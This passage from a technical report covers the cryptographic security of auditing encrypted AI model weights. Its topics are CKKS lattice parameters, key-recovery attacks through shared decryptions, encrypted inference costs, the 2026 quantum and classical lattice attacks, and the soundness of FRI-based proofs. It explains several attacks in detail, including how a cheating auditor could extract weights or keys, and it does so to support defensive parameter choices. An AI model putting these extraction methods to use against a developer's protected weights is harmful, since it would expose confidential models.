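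A higher security level leaves a margin for gradual progress in attacks. If a new method cut the exponent of the best attack by 30 percent, a 256-bit system would keep about 179 bits of security and a 128-bit system about 90. An algorithm that solves LWE quickly at every size would break both.

The numbers in the table also depend on choices that experts dispute. Researchers have criticised the analysis behind one family of attacks in the estimator, which also leaves out some other attacks. Bossuat and colleagues dropped their separate tables for quantum attackers because they expect quantum computers to speed up the relevant searches only mildly.

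Published systems do not always follow the latest tables. *Cachemir* (2026), which runs language models on encrypted inputs, uses a 1,763-bit modulus with degree 65,536. It cites an older standard for its 128-bit security, but that standard's tables stop at degree 32,768, and the modulus is 16 bits over the newer limit. The excess probably reduces security by only about one bit, but an auditor who plans to store ciphertexts for decades should rerun the estimate instead of copying a figure from a paper.

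### Sparse secrets

The table assumes that about two thirds of the secret's coefficients are nonzero. Many CKKS systems use a sparse secret, with far fewer nonzero coefficients, because bootstrapping then takes less computation. Sparsity also helps attackers, who can guess where some of the zeros are. If only 192 of 65,536 coefficients are nonzero, an attacker who picks 10,000 positions at random and assumes they are all zero has a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁶ of being right, and a correct guess leaves 10,000 fewer unknowns to find. For an ordinary secret, whose coefficients take three equally likely values, the same guess would succeed with a probability of about 2⁻¹⁵⁸⁵⁰.

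Designers can allow for such attacks, and Cheon, Son and Yhee recommend parameters for sparse secrets in *Practical FHE Parameters Against Lattice Attacks*. But Bossuat and colleagues leave these secrets out of their tables because the Lattice Estimator does not cover several of the attacks that exploit them. The standards group behind the guidelines still lists a collection of sparse-secret data as a current project on its *Security Guidelines* page. For weights that must stay confidential for decades, an ordinary secret is safer than a sparse one, and some CKKS software can bootstrap with an ordinary secret reasonably efficiently.

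### Keys that encrypt themselves

The evaluation keys also depend on circular security, the assumption that it is safe to publish information about a secret key encrypted under that same key. This assumption does not follow from the hardness of Ring-LWE. Multiplying two ciphertexts produces a term with s², where s is the secret key, and the auditor needs an encryption of s² under s to remove that term. Bootstrapping also requires encrypted information about the key.

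An encryption of s alone would be harmless, as one line of algebra shows:

a·s + e + s = (a + 1)·s + e

The right side is an ordinary Ring-LWE equation with a + 1 in place of a, and a + 1 is just as random as a. No such rewriting works for s². Cryptographers know of no attack on the self-encryptions that CKKS and TFHE use, but they have not proved that these are secure assuming Ring-LWE is hard.

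The developer can avoid assuming circular security by using a chain of keys, each encrypted only under the next. The chain has to be long enough for the whole computation, because returning to an earlier key would create a cycle. A deep network would then need either many more evaluation keys or a much larger modulus, so practical systems rely on the assumption.

### When a decrypted result gives away the key

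Li and Micciancio showed in 2021 that CKKS can leak its secret key when someone shares decrypted results. The attack needs no progress on lattice problems. In the toy example, suppose the developer decrypts the ciphertext and gives the auditor the exact result, 31 + 21X. The auditor also has b = 93 + 94X and subtracts:

b − (31 + 21X) = 62 + 73X = a·s

The error has disappeared, so the auditor, who knows a, can divide by it modulo 101 to get the secret key, s = 1 − X. The same calculation works at full size if the auditor receives the whole decrypted polynomial, or numbers precise enough to reconstruct it.

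Ordinary uses of CKKS often avoid this problem because the person who decrypts a result keeps it private. In an audit of encrypted weights, the developer decrypts the result for someone else, who also has the ciphertext. If the ciphertext and the decrypted result both end up in the audit record, anyone who later obtains the record can compute the key and read the weights.

The standard repair is noise flooding, in which the developer adds a random number f, much larger than the decryption error, to a result before releasing it. The auditor's subtraction then gives a·s − f, which is a noisy equation again. A flood 2³⁰ times as large as the error removes about 30 bits of precision, so researchers have tried to reduce the noise. *Securing Approximate Homomorphic Encryption Using Differential Privacy* (Li, Micciancio and colleagues) analyses how much is necessary. *Practical q-IND-CPA-D-Secure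 Approximate Homomorphic Encryption* (Bossuat, Costache and colleagues) presents a defence for a limited number of shared decryptions, and *IND-CPA-D and KR-D Security With Reduced Noise from the HintLWE Problem* (Ogilvie, 2025) uses less noise.

The OpenFHE library automatically adds a small amount of flooding noise in case users share results by accident. Developers who intend to share results should set the amount deliberately. Exact schemes such as TFHE can leak in a similar way when decryption fails, so their designers have to make failures extremely rare. The TFHE sample set above has an estimated failure probability of 2⁻⁶⁴ per bootstrapping.

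Noise flooding protects against an auditor who follows the protocol but not against one who cheats. The developer can't tell from a ciphertext whether it contains a test score, so a dishonest auditor could submit some of the encrypted weights instead, after adding random numbers to disguise them, and then subtract those numbers from the decrypted reply. At 32,768 weights per ciphertext, about 213,600 complete replies would reveal a 7-billion-parameter model. Submitting part of an evaluation key would be even quicker, because a complete decryption could reveal the secret key.

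An audit score needs very little precision, which helps protect the weights. If the developer releases only one number per query, rounded to a whole percentage, each reply contains less than seven bits. Extracting 7 billion weights of 8 bits each would then take more than eight billion queries. The low precision also leaves plenty of room for noise flooding. The developer should agree on this output format before handing over the ciphertexts, and should enforce a limit on decryptions.

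### How large a model can run under encryption?

*SoK* (Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues, 2026) lists 20 CKKS systems that run language models, the largest of which has 8 billion parameters. Encrypted inference is still roughly 10,000 times slower than ordinary inference. Only a fifth of the systems both keep the entire prompt encrypted and run a standard model without retraining or altering it. An auditor needs the unmodified model, because testing a modified one may reveal little about the model in use.

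| System | Model | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, 128 encrypted tokens | One H100 | 366 seconds |
| Jayashankar and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, encrypted prompt | Several GPUs | 43 seconds to the first output token |
| Park and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, 4,096 tokens, the last 128 encrypted | Eight RTX 4090s | 85 seconds for the prompt, then 33 seconds per output token |

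The last row comes from *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, in which Park, Park and colleagues (2026) measured one of the model's 32 blocks and multiplied the result by 32. All three systems leave the weights unencrypted, and Fan and colleagues even treat them as public information.

At the speed Fan and colleagues report, a thousand multiple-choice questions of 128 tokens each would take just over four days on one GPU. Free-form answers are much slower. A 200-token answer at 33 seconds per token takes almost two hours on eight GPUs, so an auditor would do better to choose tests that need only one pass through the model.

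Encrypting the weights would add to these times, though perhaps not enormously. *Fast Homomorphic Linear Algebra with BLAS* (Bae, Cheon and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to multiply encrypted square matrices that is only 4 to 12 times slower than ordinary double-precision arithmetic. That result covers only large matrix products, not the bootstrapping and approximations that a full model needs. If encrypted weights made the whole computation ten times slower, the thousand questions would take six weeks on one GPU, or about four days on ten.

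*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) rejects homomorphic encryption for its own design because it is several orders of magnitude too slow. That is sensible for a service that has to answer users quickly, but an audit can wait a few days. The size of frontier models is a bigger obstacle. Encrypted at 28.6 megabytes per 32,768 weights, DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters would take up about 590 terabytes. Splitting the weights among several organisations would avoid these huge ciphertexts, but would require trusting the organisations not to pool their shares.

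## How well have lattice assumptions held up against new attacks?

The encrypted weights in the auditor's archive stay secret only while Ring-LWE stays hard. Since Regev introduced LWE in 2005, nobody has published a practical attack on it or its structured forms at well-chosen sizes. But in November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves structured forms much faster than cryptographers expected when the ring degree is very large. Homomorphic encryption uses much larger ring degrees than ordinary encryption.

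### How attackers search a lattice

An attacker first turns the noisy equations into a search for a short vector. Write all the equations together as b = As + e modulo q, where A contains the public coefficients, and the secret s and the errors e are small. Then look at all lists of whole numbers (x, y, z) that satisfy

Ax + y = zb mod q

Adding two such lists gives another one, so they form a lattice. One of its points, (s, e, 1), is far shorter than almost all the others, and anyone who finds it has the secret key.

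Finding the shortest vector in a lattice is easy in a few dimensions. Bernstein (2024), in *Algorithms for attacking lattices*, mentions work from 1967 that did this in up to ten dimensions by listing candidates. In 1982, Lenstra, Lenstra and Lovász published LLL, a fast method for any dimension, but it only guarantees vectors within some factor of the shortest length, and that factor grows exponentially with the dimension. Today's best attacks combine the two ideas. They start with a set of long vectors that generates the lattice, find the shortest vector within a block of β of them, use it to improve the set, and move on to the next block.

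Larger blocks lead to shorter vectors but take more work. The fastest way to handle a block is sieving, which collects a huge list of vectors and subtracts similar ones from each other to get shorter ones. Sieving takes about 2^(0.292β) steps for a block of size β, or 2¹¹⁷ for β = 400. Researchers lowered the constant in the exponent from 0.415 to 0.292 between 2008 and 2016, and by 2025 nobody had lowered it further. Quantum computers would help only a little, because the best quantum sieves have a constant of about 0.257, which gives 2¹⁰³ steps for the same block.

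These attacks essentially ignore algebraic structure, as Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains.

This is a good record, but it consists largely of estimates. Wenger, Saxena and colleagues (2024) point out in *Benchmarking Attacks on Learning with Errors* that most research estimates how much computation an attack would need instead of running it, and may therefore miss details that matter in practice. The record is worse for sparse secrets. According to the Lattice Estimator, an attacker with modest resources could already break LWE when the secret is small and very sparse. Pulles and Vié, in *Accelerating the Primal Hybrid Attack against Sparse LWE using GPUs*, built an efficient open-source version of one such attack.

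### False alarms and real breaks

On 10 April 2024, *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* (Chen, 2024) announced a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for LWE when the modulus exceeds the noise by a large enough factor. *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique* (Schneier, 2024) quoted a reminder that earlier algorithms of this kind had turned out to be wrong or to work only in simple special cases. Eight days after the announcement, two researchers independently found an error in the algorithm's ninth step. Chen could not repair it and withdrew the claim.

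If the algorithm had worked, it would have endangered homomorphic encryption more than ordinary encryption, because homomorphic encryption can use a much larger modulus relative to its error. The modulus of ML-KEM, the US standard for exchanging keys, is about 2,700 times its typical error. In CKKS, a homomorphic encryption scheme, a 1,747-bit modulus is about 2¹⁷⁴⁵ times the typical error.

In August 2026, Daniel Simon of Amazon Web Services claimed a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem. In this problem, an attacker receives many quantum states, each combining an unknown number x with x + s, and has to find s. Regev had shown how to turn LWE into this problem, so a fast solution could have broken lattice encryption. The manuscript appeared on 6 August, according to *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?* (fprox, 2026). Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan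 and Mark Zhandry refuted it nine days later. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) explains that the algorithm discards information it needs, so a better proof could not make it work.

A year earlier, Bai, Jangir and colleagues (2025) had made real progress on a related problem. *A quasi-polynomial time quantum algorithm for the extrapolated dihedral coset problem* solves a version in which the attacker gets richer quantum states. The algorithm needs more of these states than anyone knows how to make from LWE equations, so it does not break LWE.

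The assumption behind SIKE, a key-exchange scheme based on isogenies (maps between elliptic curves) rather than lattices, failed with almost no warning. In early July 2022, the US standards institute NIST kept SIKE in its post-quantum competition for another round. By the end of the month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru had published an attack that recovered keys for the smallest parameter set in about an hour on one processor core. The design behind SIKE was eleven years old. To make key exchange possible, its users published where their secret isogeny sent certain points, and the attack exploited this extra information. Finding an isogeny between two curves without such information is still hard.

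Structured lattices also give attackers more to exploit. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed signature scheme that used them, in July 2026. Wetmore (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* that HAWK's designers then withdrew it from NIST's process. According to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), HAWK relies on the module lattice isomorphism problem, which involves finding a hidden match between two lattices. CKKS and ML-KEM do not use this problem, so the attack does not apply to them.

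A scheme can also fail while its hardness assumption holds. In Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026), *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, AI agents searched for flaws and humans reviewed the results. Eight published constructions, several lattice-based, did not do what their designers claimed, and none of these failures required an advance against the underlying hard problems. In one case, a commitment based on a relative of Ring-LWE could be opened to any message, which would make it useless for committing to a model's weights.

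### The quantum algorithm of November 2026

Anthropic published four papers about lattices on 30 November 2026. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 cryptographers, published its assessment the same day. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that unreleased Claude models produced the results, and that Anthropic shared drafts with the US government and independent cryptographers two weeks before publication.

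The most important of the four papers gives a quantum algorithm for problems on module lattices, including some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) states its running time, apart from less important factors, as

n^(poly(k) · log n)

Here n is the ring degree, k is the rank, and poly(k) is some polynomial in k. In ML-KEM, the secret consists of k polynomials with n coefficients each. The algorithm works for power-of-two cyclotomic rings, in which X^n = −1 and n is a power of two. ML-KEM, ML-DSA and CKKS all use these rings.

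For a fixed rank, this running time is quasi-polynomial, which means that it grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. Since n equals 2^(log₂ n), the simplest example, n^(log₂ n), can be written as 2^((log₂ n)²):

| n | Polynomial: n³ | Quasi-polynomial: n^(log₂ n) | Exponential: 2^(n/4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2²⁴ | 2⁶⁴ | 2⁶⁴ |
| 1,024 | 2³⁰ | 2¹⁰⁰ | 2²⁵⁶ |
| 65,536 | 2⁴⁸ | 2²⁵⁶ | 2¹⁶³⁸⁴ |

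At n = 256, the degree that ML-KEM uses, the second and third formulas happen to give the same value, so a quasi-polynomial algorithm has no advantage there. The real algorithm needs far more than 2⁶⁴ operations, because poly(k) and the constants it contains multiply the exponent. If they come to 16, the exponent rises from 64 to 1,024. CIRG found that, even under assumptions that favour the attacker, the algorithm would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break ML-KEM-512 or ML-DSA-44, the smallest parameter sets. Trying every possible secret key of ML-KEM-512 would take about 2¹⁴³⁷ attempts, while the best earlier attacks need roughly 2¹²⁸ to 2¹⁵⁰ operations. Martin explains that computer scientists call algorithms like this "galactic", meaning that they have a theoretical advantage but need too much computation to run.

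Experts disagree about how worrying this is in the long run. Shortly before the paper came out, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that the structured problems "can no longer be considered quantumly hard". He added in a later update, reproduced in Tsai's *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (2026), that the computation required also grows exponentially with a polynomial in the rank. The effect on encryption may therefore depend strongly on whether someone can reduce that growth.

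Anthropic lowered its long-term confidence in ML-KEM and ML-DSA but concluded, after testing, that the method could not become a practical threat. CIRG expects improvements soon and leaves open whether they will reach systems in use. CIRG's caution makes more sense for weights that must stay secret for decades, because one company's failure to improve a new algorithm is weak evidence about what other researchers, with better AI, will achieve in twenty years.

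The other three papers strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices. Much of that theory consists of reductions. Regev's original reduction shows that anyone who can solve random LWE equations could also use a quantum computer to find fairly short vectors in every lattice of a related size, including the hardest ones. Anthropic also reported no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no better attack on ordinary computers against any mainstream lattice system. CIRG regards these findings as meaningful evidence that unstructured systems are secure. The failed searches would be stronger evidence if Anthropic said how hard it had looked, and CIRG asks AI companies to publish that information.

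### What the new algorithm means for encrypted weights

ML-KEM's three versions all have ring degree n = 256 and gain strength by raising the module rank k from 2 to 3 to 4. The new algorithm slows down rapidly as k increases. CKKS normally has a single secret polynomial, and developers who want more security at the same modulus raise the ring degree, which helps much less against the new algorithm.

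CIRG's figures cover only ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and there appears to be no public estimate of the attack's cost at the sizes that homomorphic encryption uses. A simplified formula can at least illustrate the problem. Suppose the attack takes 2^(A·(log₂ n)²) operations, where A combines the effect of the rank with all the hidden constants. The last column shows how small A would have to be for the new attack to match the best earlier one:

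| Parameters | Ring degree n | (log₂ n)² | Best earlier attack | A needed to match it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM-512 | 256 | 64 | about 2¹²⁸ | 2 |
| CKKS, 128-bit | 65,536 | 256 | 2¹²⁸ | 0.5 |
| CKKS, 256-bit | 131,072 | 289 | 2²⁵⁶ | 0.89 |

CIRG's bound implies that A is above 15 for ML-KEM-512. With the same A, breaking CKKS at degree 65,536 would take more than 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ operations. A could be smaller for CKKS, because CKKS has one secret polynomial and ML-KEM-512 has two. If poly(k) were k³, A would fall by a factor of eight, and the attack would still take about 2⁵⁰⁰ operations.

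So the large ring degree does not make CKKS an easy target today, but an improved algorithm would be a problem. If A fell to 0.5, the 128-bit parameters would provide exactly 128 bits of security against the new attack. Doubling the ring degree would raise that to only about 145 bits, while raising security against older attacks to 256 bits.

These calculations leave out the modulus and the noise, which strongly affect every attack on LWE. In the lattice search above, the point (s, e, 1) stands out more when the errors are small and the modulus is large, so the attacker can find it with smaller blocks. Bai and colleagues summarise the cost of known attacks on ordinary computers as

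2^O(n · log q · log n / (log q − log e)²)

where n is the number of unknowns, q the modulus and e the size of the errors. Leaving out the slowly growing log n and the hidden constant, the exponent is about 46 for ML-KEM-512, which has 512 unknowns and a 12-bit modulus. It is about 38 for CKKS with 65,536 unknowns and a 1,747-bit modulus. CKKS has 128 times as many unknowns but is not harder to break. If its modulus grew to around 8,000 bits, even LLL, the method from 1982, should in principle find the key.

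The published running time of Anthropic's algorithm does not separate the effect of the modulus from that of the noise. Ryan warns that both have an outsized impact on whether such an attack succeeds. CKKS gives an attacker more freedom to adjust them, because anyone can round its equations to a smaller modulus. At degree 65,536, rounding from a 1,747-bit modulus to a 32-bit one would raise the typical error from about 3 to about 60, which is still tiny next to a modulus of four billion. If an algorithm works only for certain combinations of modulus and noise, an attacker can probably convert CKKS equations into one of them. ML-KEM's modulus is 3,329, which leaves much less room for such rounding.

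Homomorphic encryption also lacks a protection that ordinary encryption usually has, a second algorithm that an attacker must also break. According to Martin, about 70 percent of the browser traffic that reaches Cloudflare uses ML-KEM, typically together with an older algorithm. An auditor cannot compute on weights through a second, unrelated layer of encryption. The developer can add such a layer for transport and storage, but it does not protect against an auditor who removes it to run the tests, or a thief who copies the ciphertexts at that point. NIST has chosen HQC, which uses different mathematics, as a backup for ML-KEM, but HQC cannot replace CKKS because it does not support computing on encrypted data.

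The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who co-founded a company that sells homomorphic encryption, gives a reassuring view of the results. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) stresses that the results do not weaken unstructured lattices, and advises choosing parameters that can withstand further progress by AI. Both points are right, but neither fully covers CKKS, which uses structured lattices and usually adds a margin by raising the ring degree.

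### Slightly faster attacks on ordinary computers

Two results from autumn 2026 concern attacks that need no quantum computer. Both attacks take subexponential time, but the time they save is tiny at any realistic size.

The first builds on the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Smart (2026), in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, is a derivation that ChatGPT wrote with a lot of prompting from the cryptographer Nigel Smart. It deals mainly with Ring-LWE whose secret coefficients are all 0 or 1. The attack keeps only the lowest r bits of each equation, writes the multiplication as a large network of yes-or-no constraints, and solves the network with the method behind the refutation. If one theorem from the earlier preprints holds, the running time for one ring equation is

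2^O(nr / √log(nr))

The number of bits r depends on the size of the errors. For errors within a range of 39 values, which roughly fits CKKS, r = 8 is enough. At n = 65,536, nr is 2¹⁹, and the square root of 19 is about 4.4. With a hidden constant of 1, the attack would take about 2¹²⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps, whereas trying every secret would take 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶. The constant would have to be below about 0.001 for the attack to beat 2¹²⁸. CKKS's large modulus makes it easier to attack with lattice reduction, but it doesn't help this method, which discards most of the modulus. According to the derivation, the method only becomes worthwhile at "astronomical" sizes.

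The second result applies to plain LWE and needs no unproved assumption. In *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (2026), Han, Gao and Hu gave an algorithm that distinguishes LWE equations from random ones in time

2^Θ(n / ln ln n)

The proof covers small errors with a modulus that is polynomial in n, and larger errors with a somewhat larger modulus. The double logarithm grows very slowly, from about 1.8 at n = 512 to 2.4 at n = 65,536, so with a constant of 1, the exponents would be around 280 and 27,000. The algorithm also needs as much memory as time. The proof does not directly cover Module-LWE, and therefore does not directly cover ML-KEM. The result is valuable because this bound is proven, while estimates for lattice reduction rely on heuristics, but it is not a reason to change parameters.

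### What would unstructured lattices cost?

Plain LWE held up better in 2026 than its structured forms. Aaronson recalls asking, when NIST chose its standards, why its experts did not accept larger keys in exchange for a safer problem. For ordinary encryption, the added key size is moderate. FrodoKEM, a key-exchange scheme based on plain LWE, has public keys of 9,616 bytes, about twelve times as large as those of ML-KEM-512.

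Removing all the lattice structure would add far more overhead to homomorphic encryption, but a developer could remove part of it with much less overhead. CKKS also works with several secret polynomials, as ML-KEM does. Four polynomials of degree 16,384 have 65,536 unknowns in total, the same number as before. Each ciphertext then consists of five polynomials and holds 8,192 weights, so each weight takes up 2.5 times as much space. An encrypted model with 7 billion parameters would grow from 6.1 to about 15 terabytes. The evaluation key for multiplication would have to cover ten products of secret polynomials instead of one. The benefit would be a higher rank, which slows the new quantum algorithm most. But these lattices still have structure, and a better algorithm might depend less on the rank.

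Removing the structure completely makes multiplication the main obstacle. In plain LWE with 65,536 unknowns and the same modulus, an encryption of a single weight is 14.3 megabytes. Packing many weights together can bring the encrypted model back to about the size of the ring version. But the ring version's evaluation key encrypts only s², while the plain version's must encrypt every product sᵢsⱼ of two secret numbers. There are about 2.1 billion of these products, so the key would be at least 31 petabytes.

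Most of that is random numbers, which the auditor can regenerate from a short seed, so the stored part could shrink to about 470 gigabytes. The auditor would still have to process about 2⁴⁷ large numbers for one multiplication. The ring version needs about 2²⁰ basic steps, roughly a hundred million times fewer, and multiplies 32,768 pairs of values at once.

TFHE would be a better starting point because it needs only a small modulus. Its ordinary ciphertexts already use plain LWE, but its bootstrapping keys use rings. An attacker who broke those keys could recover the key that protects the weights. Replacing each ring of degree 2,048 with plain matrices would make the bootstrapping keys about 500 times as large and remove the ring technique that makes TFHE's lookup tables fast. No one appears to have published timings for a neural network under such a scheme.

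## Do hash-based and lattice-based proofs last longer?

If the developer in the running example had used a hash-based proof, a machine that computes discrete logarithms would not help anyone forge it in 2036, because the proof would contain no curve points and have no trapdoor to compute. It would still need a sound hash function and cautious parameters. In late 2025, mathematicians disproved a conjecture that most deployed hash-based systems had relied on to keep their proofs short. Lattice-based proofs can be much shorter and also resist Shor's algorithm, but they are newer and usually depend on structured lattices.

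### From a computation to a few random checks

Suppose a developer wants to prove that a program started with 1 and doubled it three times. The list of values along the way, called the trace, is 1, 2, 4, 8. In this toy version, all arithmetic is modulo 17.

1. The developer finds the polynomial of degree 3 or less that takes the trace values at X = 1, 4, 16 and 13, which are successive powers of 4. It is f(X) = 8 + X + 3X² + 6X³.
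2. Multiplying X by 4 moves one step along the trace, so correct doubling means that f(4X) − 2f(X) is zero at X = 1, 4 and 16. The difference is then divisible by (X − 1)(X − 4)(X − 16), and here the quotient is −2. A wrong step would leave a remainder.
3. The developer evaluates f at eight points, ±1, ±2, ±4 and ±8, hashes the values into a Merkle tree and sends the root.
4. The auditor sends a random number, say 5. The developer splits f into even and odd powers, (8 + 3X²) + X(1 + 6X²), and uses the auditor's number to combine the two halves. With Y = X², the result is 8 + 3Y + 5(1 + 6Y) = 13 − Y. It needs only four points, whose values go into a second tree. Another random number, 3, reduces it to the constant 13 − 3 = 10.
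5. The auditor picks a point, say X = 2. The developer reveals f(2) = 2 and f(−2) = 4, with the hashes that link them to the root. The even half at Y = 4 must be (2 + 4)/2 = 3, and the odd half must be (2 − 4)/(2·2) = 8. The second tree should therefore contain 3 + 5·8 = 43, or 9, at that point. It does, because 13 − 4 = 9. A similar check links the second tree to the constant 10.

Steps 3 to 5 make up a protocol called FRI. *FASTAR* (2026), a hardware design that speeds up FRI, divides it into a commit phase, which does the folding, and a query phase, which does the spot checks. A full system also runs FRI on the quotient from step 2. That quotient is a low-degree polynomial only if every step of the trace is correct. For a neural network, the trace contains the weights and all the intermediate results.

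The auditor can catch cheating because there are eight values, and four would be enough to determine f. The list of eight is a codeword of a Reed–Solomon code, and the ratio 4/8 is the code's rate. Two different polynomials of degree 3 or less agree on at most three points, so a developer who switches to another polynomial has to change at least five of the eight values.

A false proof can still pass by luck. *Codes on any Cayley Graph have an Interactive Oracle Proof of Proximity* (2025) separately calculates the chance that folding hides the errors and the chance that the queries miss them. Drawing the random numbers from a larger field reduces the first chance, and making more queries reduces the second.

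### What quantum search can do to a hash

*Isabelle/STARK* (2026), a computer-checked treatment of these proofs, explains that a forger who wants to open one Merkle root to two different values at the same position needs a hash collision somewhere on the path. An ordinary computer needs about 2¹²⁸ steps to find a collision for a 256-bit hash.

According to *Proof in a Bottle* (2026), a quantum computer needs about 2^(N/3) steps to find a collision in an N-bit hash, or roughly 2⁸⁵ for 256 bits. The rumoured cube-root attack on P-256 takes the same number of steps, but the quantum attack would be far harder to carry out because its steps are quantum operations and it also needs a table with about 2⁸⁵ entries. A developer who wants more margin can use a 384-bit hash, which raises the count to 2¹²⁸.

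Old commitments are safer than new ones. A developer making a new commitment can choose both files freely, so they only need a collision, which is any two inputs with the same hash. To reopen a Merkle root from 2026 to different weights, they need a second preimage, which is another input with the same hash as a given one. Finding one takes about 2¹²⁸ quantum steps for a 256-bit hash. Researchers published collisions for the hash function MD5 in 2004, but no practical way to find second preimages for it is publicly known.

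The Fiat-Shamir step, which replaces the auditor's random choices with hash outputs, gives a forger another way to cheat. The forger can prepare a false proof, hash it to see which points will be checked, and change it slightly and try again if those points would expose the errors. If each attempt succeeds with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, the forger needs about 2¹²⁸ attempts on an ordinary computer, or about 2⁶⁴ using Grover's algorithm on a quantum computer.

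Making 2⁶⁴ attempts would be very slow because the steps of Grover's algorithm have to run one after another. Google's estimate for breaking an elliptic curve implies about 65,000 Toffoli gates per second. At that rate, even if each attempt took only 10,000 gates, 2⁶⁴ attempts would take about 90 billion years. A million machines would shorten this only a thousandfold. A developer who doesn't want to rely on quantum computers staying slow can aim for an error of 2⁻²⁵⁶, which requires twice as many queries and a larger field.

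Alessandro Chiesa, Peter Manohar and Nicholas Spooner proved in 2019 that proofs of this type remain sound against quantum attackers if the hash behaves like a random function. The flaws that Anthropic and OpenAI found in 2026 also don't seem to affect the main hash functions, because one of the unaffected US post-quantum standards is a signature scheme built entirely from SHA-2 or SHA-3 hashes.

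### How many queries are enough?

*A Comparative Analysis of zk-SNARKs and zk-STARKs* (2025) calls FRI post-quantum secure because it uses only hashes and polynomial arithmetic. The paper is right about quantum computers, but many systems that use FRI also rely on an unproved mathematical claim to justify making fewer queries.

If a false table agrees with some low-degree polynomial on a fraction a of its points, one query misses the difference with probability at most a, and t queries miss it with probability at most aᵗ. *Proximity Gaps for Gabidulin Codes and Applications* (2026) uses the same formula for a related test. How many queries the auditor needs depends on how large a can be for a table that the protocol is supposed to reject. For n points and k coefficients, Harsha, Kumar and Saptharishi (2026), in *Reed-Solomon Codes at Capacity*, give three thresholds. At rate 1/2, they lead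 to these numbers:

| Threshold | Points in agreement | Share at rate 1/2 | Queries for 128 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique decoding | (n + k)/2 | 75% | 309 |
| Johnson bound | √(nk) | 70.7% | 256 |
| Capacity | k | 50% | 128 |

If the required agreement with the table is above the unique-decoding threshold, at most one polynomial fits. Above the Johnson bound, which is lower, several may fit, but never very many. Capacity is the absolute lower limit, because any k points in the table lie on some polynomial with k coefficients.

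Folding makes the analysis harder because the developer mixes two halves with a random number, and two bad halves might combine into a good table. A proximity gap rules this out. Goyal and Guruswami's *Optimal Proximity Gaps for Subspace-Design Codes and (Random) Reed-Solomon Codes* defines it to mean that either all the mixtures are close to the code or most of them are far from it. Mathematicians had proved that the gap holds up to the Johnson bound, but many designers assumed that it held up to capacity, which let them halve the number of queries.

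In November 2025, several papers showed that the strongest versions of this assumption are false. *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart, 2025) disproved up-to-capacity conjectures behind FRI and three of its successors. The following month, *Small-field hash-based SNARGs are less sound than conjectured* (Fenzi and Sanso, 2025) described attacks on small-field systems with parameters in the range used in practice.

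Skatharoudis (2026) points out in *SoK: Hash-Based Polynomial Commitments and Low-Degree Tests* that the results do not affect soundness up to the Johnson bound. Mohnblatt (2025) estimates in *Proximity Gaps* that moving to proven parameters roughly doubles proof size and checking time but hardly changes proving time. Moving only to the nearest parameters that nobody has disproved adds 2 to 3 percent.

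The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the blockchain's development, responded by demanding 128 bits of provable security, according to CryptoSlate's *Ethereum Foundation refocuses to security over speed*. It also sponsored the Proximity Prize for settling the remaining questions, which *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement* (Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi, 2026) sets out. In August 2026, the foundation wrote that the full 128-bit guarantee of deployed systems still depended on conjectures (*Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration*).

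Weeks later, mathematicians working with AI proved a version of the claim. Joshua Brakensiek and four colleagues showed how to decode Reed–Solomon codes almost up to capacity, and Jeronimo (2026), in *Algorithmic List Decoding at Capacity and Optimal Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes*, extended their method to proximity gaps. Jeronimo's theorem applies to prime fields at a fixed distance from capacity, with error n^C/q, where q is the field size and C depends on that distance. It does not contradict the earlier disproofs, which concern codes without such a guarantee, including some close to capacity. *List-Decoding Counterexamples Yield Lower Bounds on Mutual Correlated Agreement Error* (2026) recounts that for any fixed power of n, some Reed–Solomon codes exceed it.

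The theorem does not yet justify shorter proofs in practice. If C were 10 and the table had 2²⁹ points, the field would need about 418 bits to bring the error down to 2⁻¹²⁸. Current systems use much smaller fields. *Affine Combiners for Reed-Solomon Proximity Gaps* (2026) gives an example in which 136 or 160 bits are enough, depending on how the verifier mixes the tables.

For an audit, the proven parameters are the better choice. They add a few megabytes, but their bound is a theorem, so no later discovery can weaken it. An auditor should also be careful with systems that set different security levels for different uses. *Northstar* (2026), a proof system for lattice arithmetic, aims for about 100 bits for proofs that someone checks online and about 128 for data that stays public for a long time. A proof that a court may check ten years later needs at least the higher level.

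The codes in these proofs are public, so attacks on code-based encryption do not affect them. The encryption scheme McEliece, by contrast, depends on hiding the structure of a code. *Beyond LWE* (2026) reports that new attacks using ordinary computers led Germany's cybersecurity agency in 2026 to advise against new deployments of McEliece.

### When a computation can predict its own challenge

In early 2025, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed that the Fiat-Shamir step can fail even when the hash function has no flaw. They attacked GKR, a protocol that chains sumchecks through the layers of a computation. Many provers for neural networks use the same approach.

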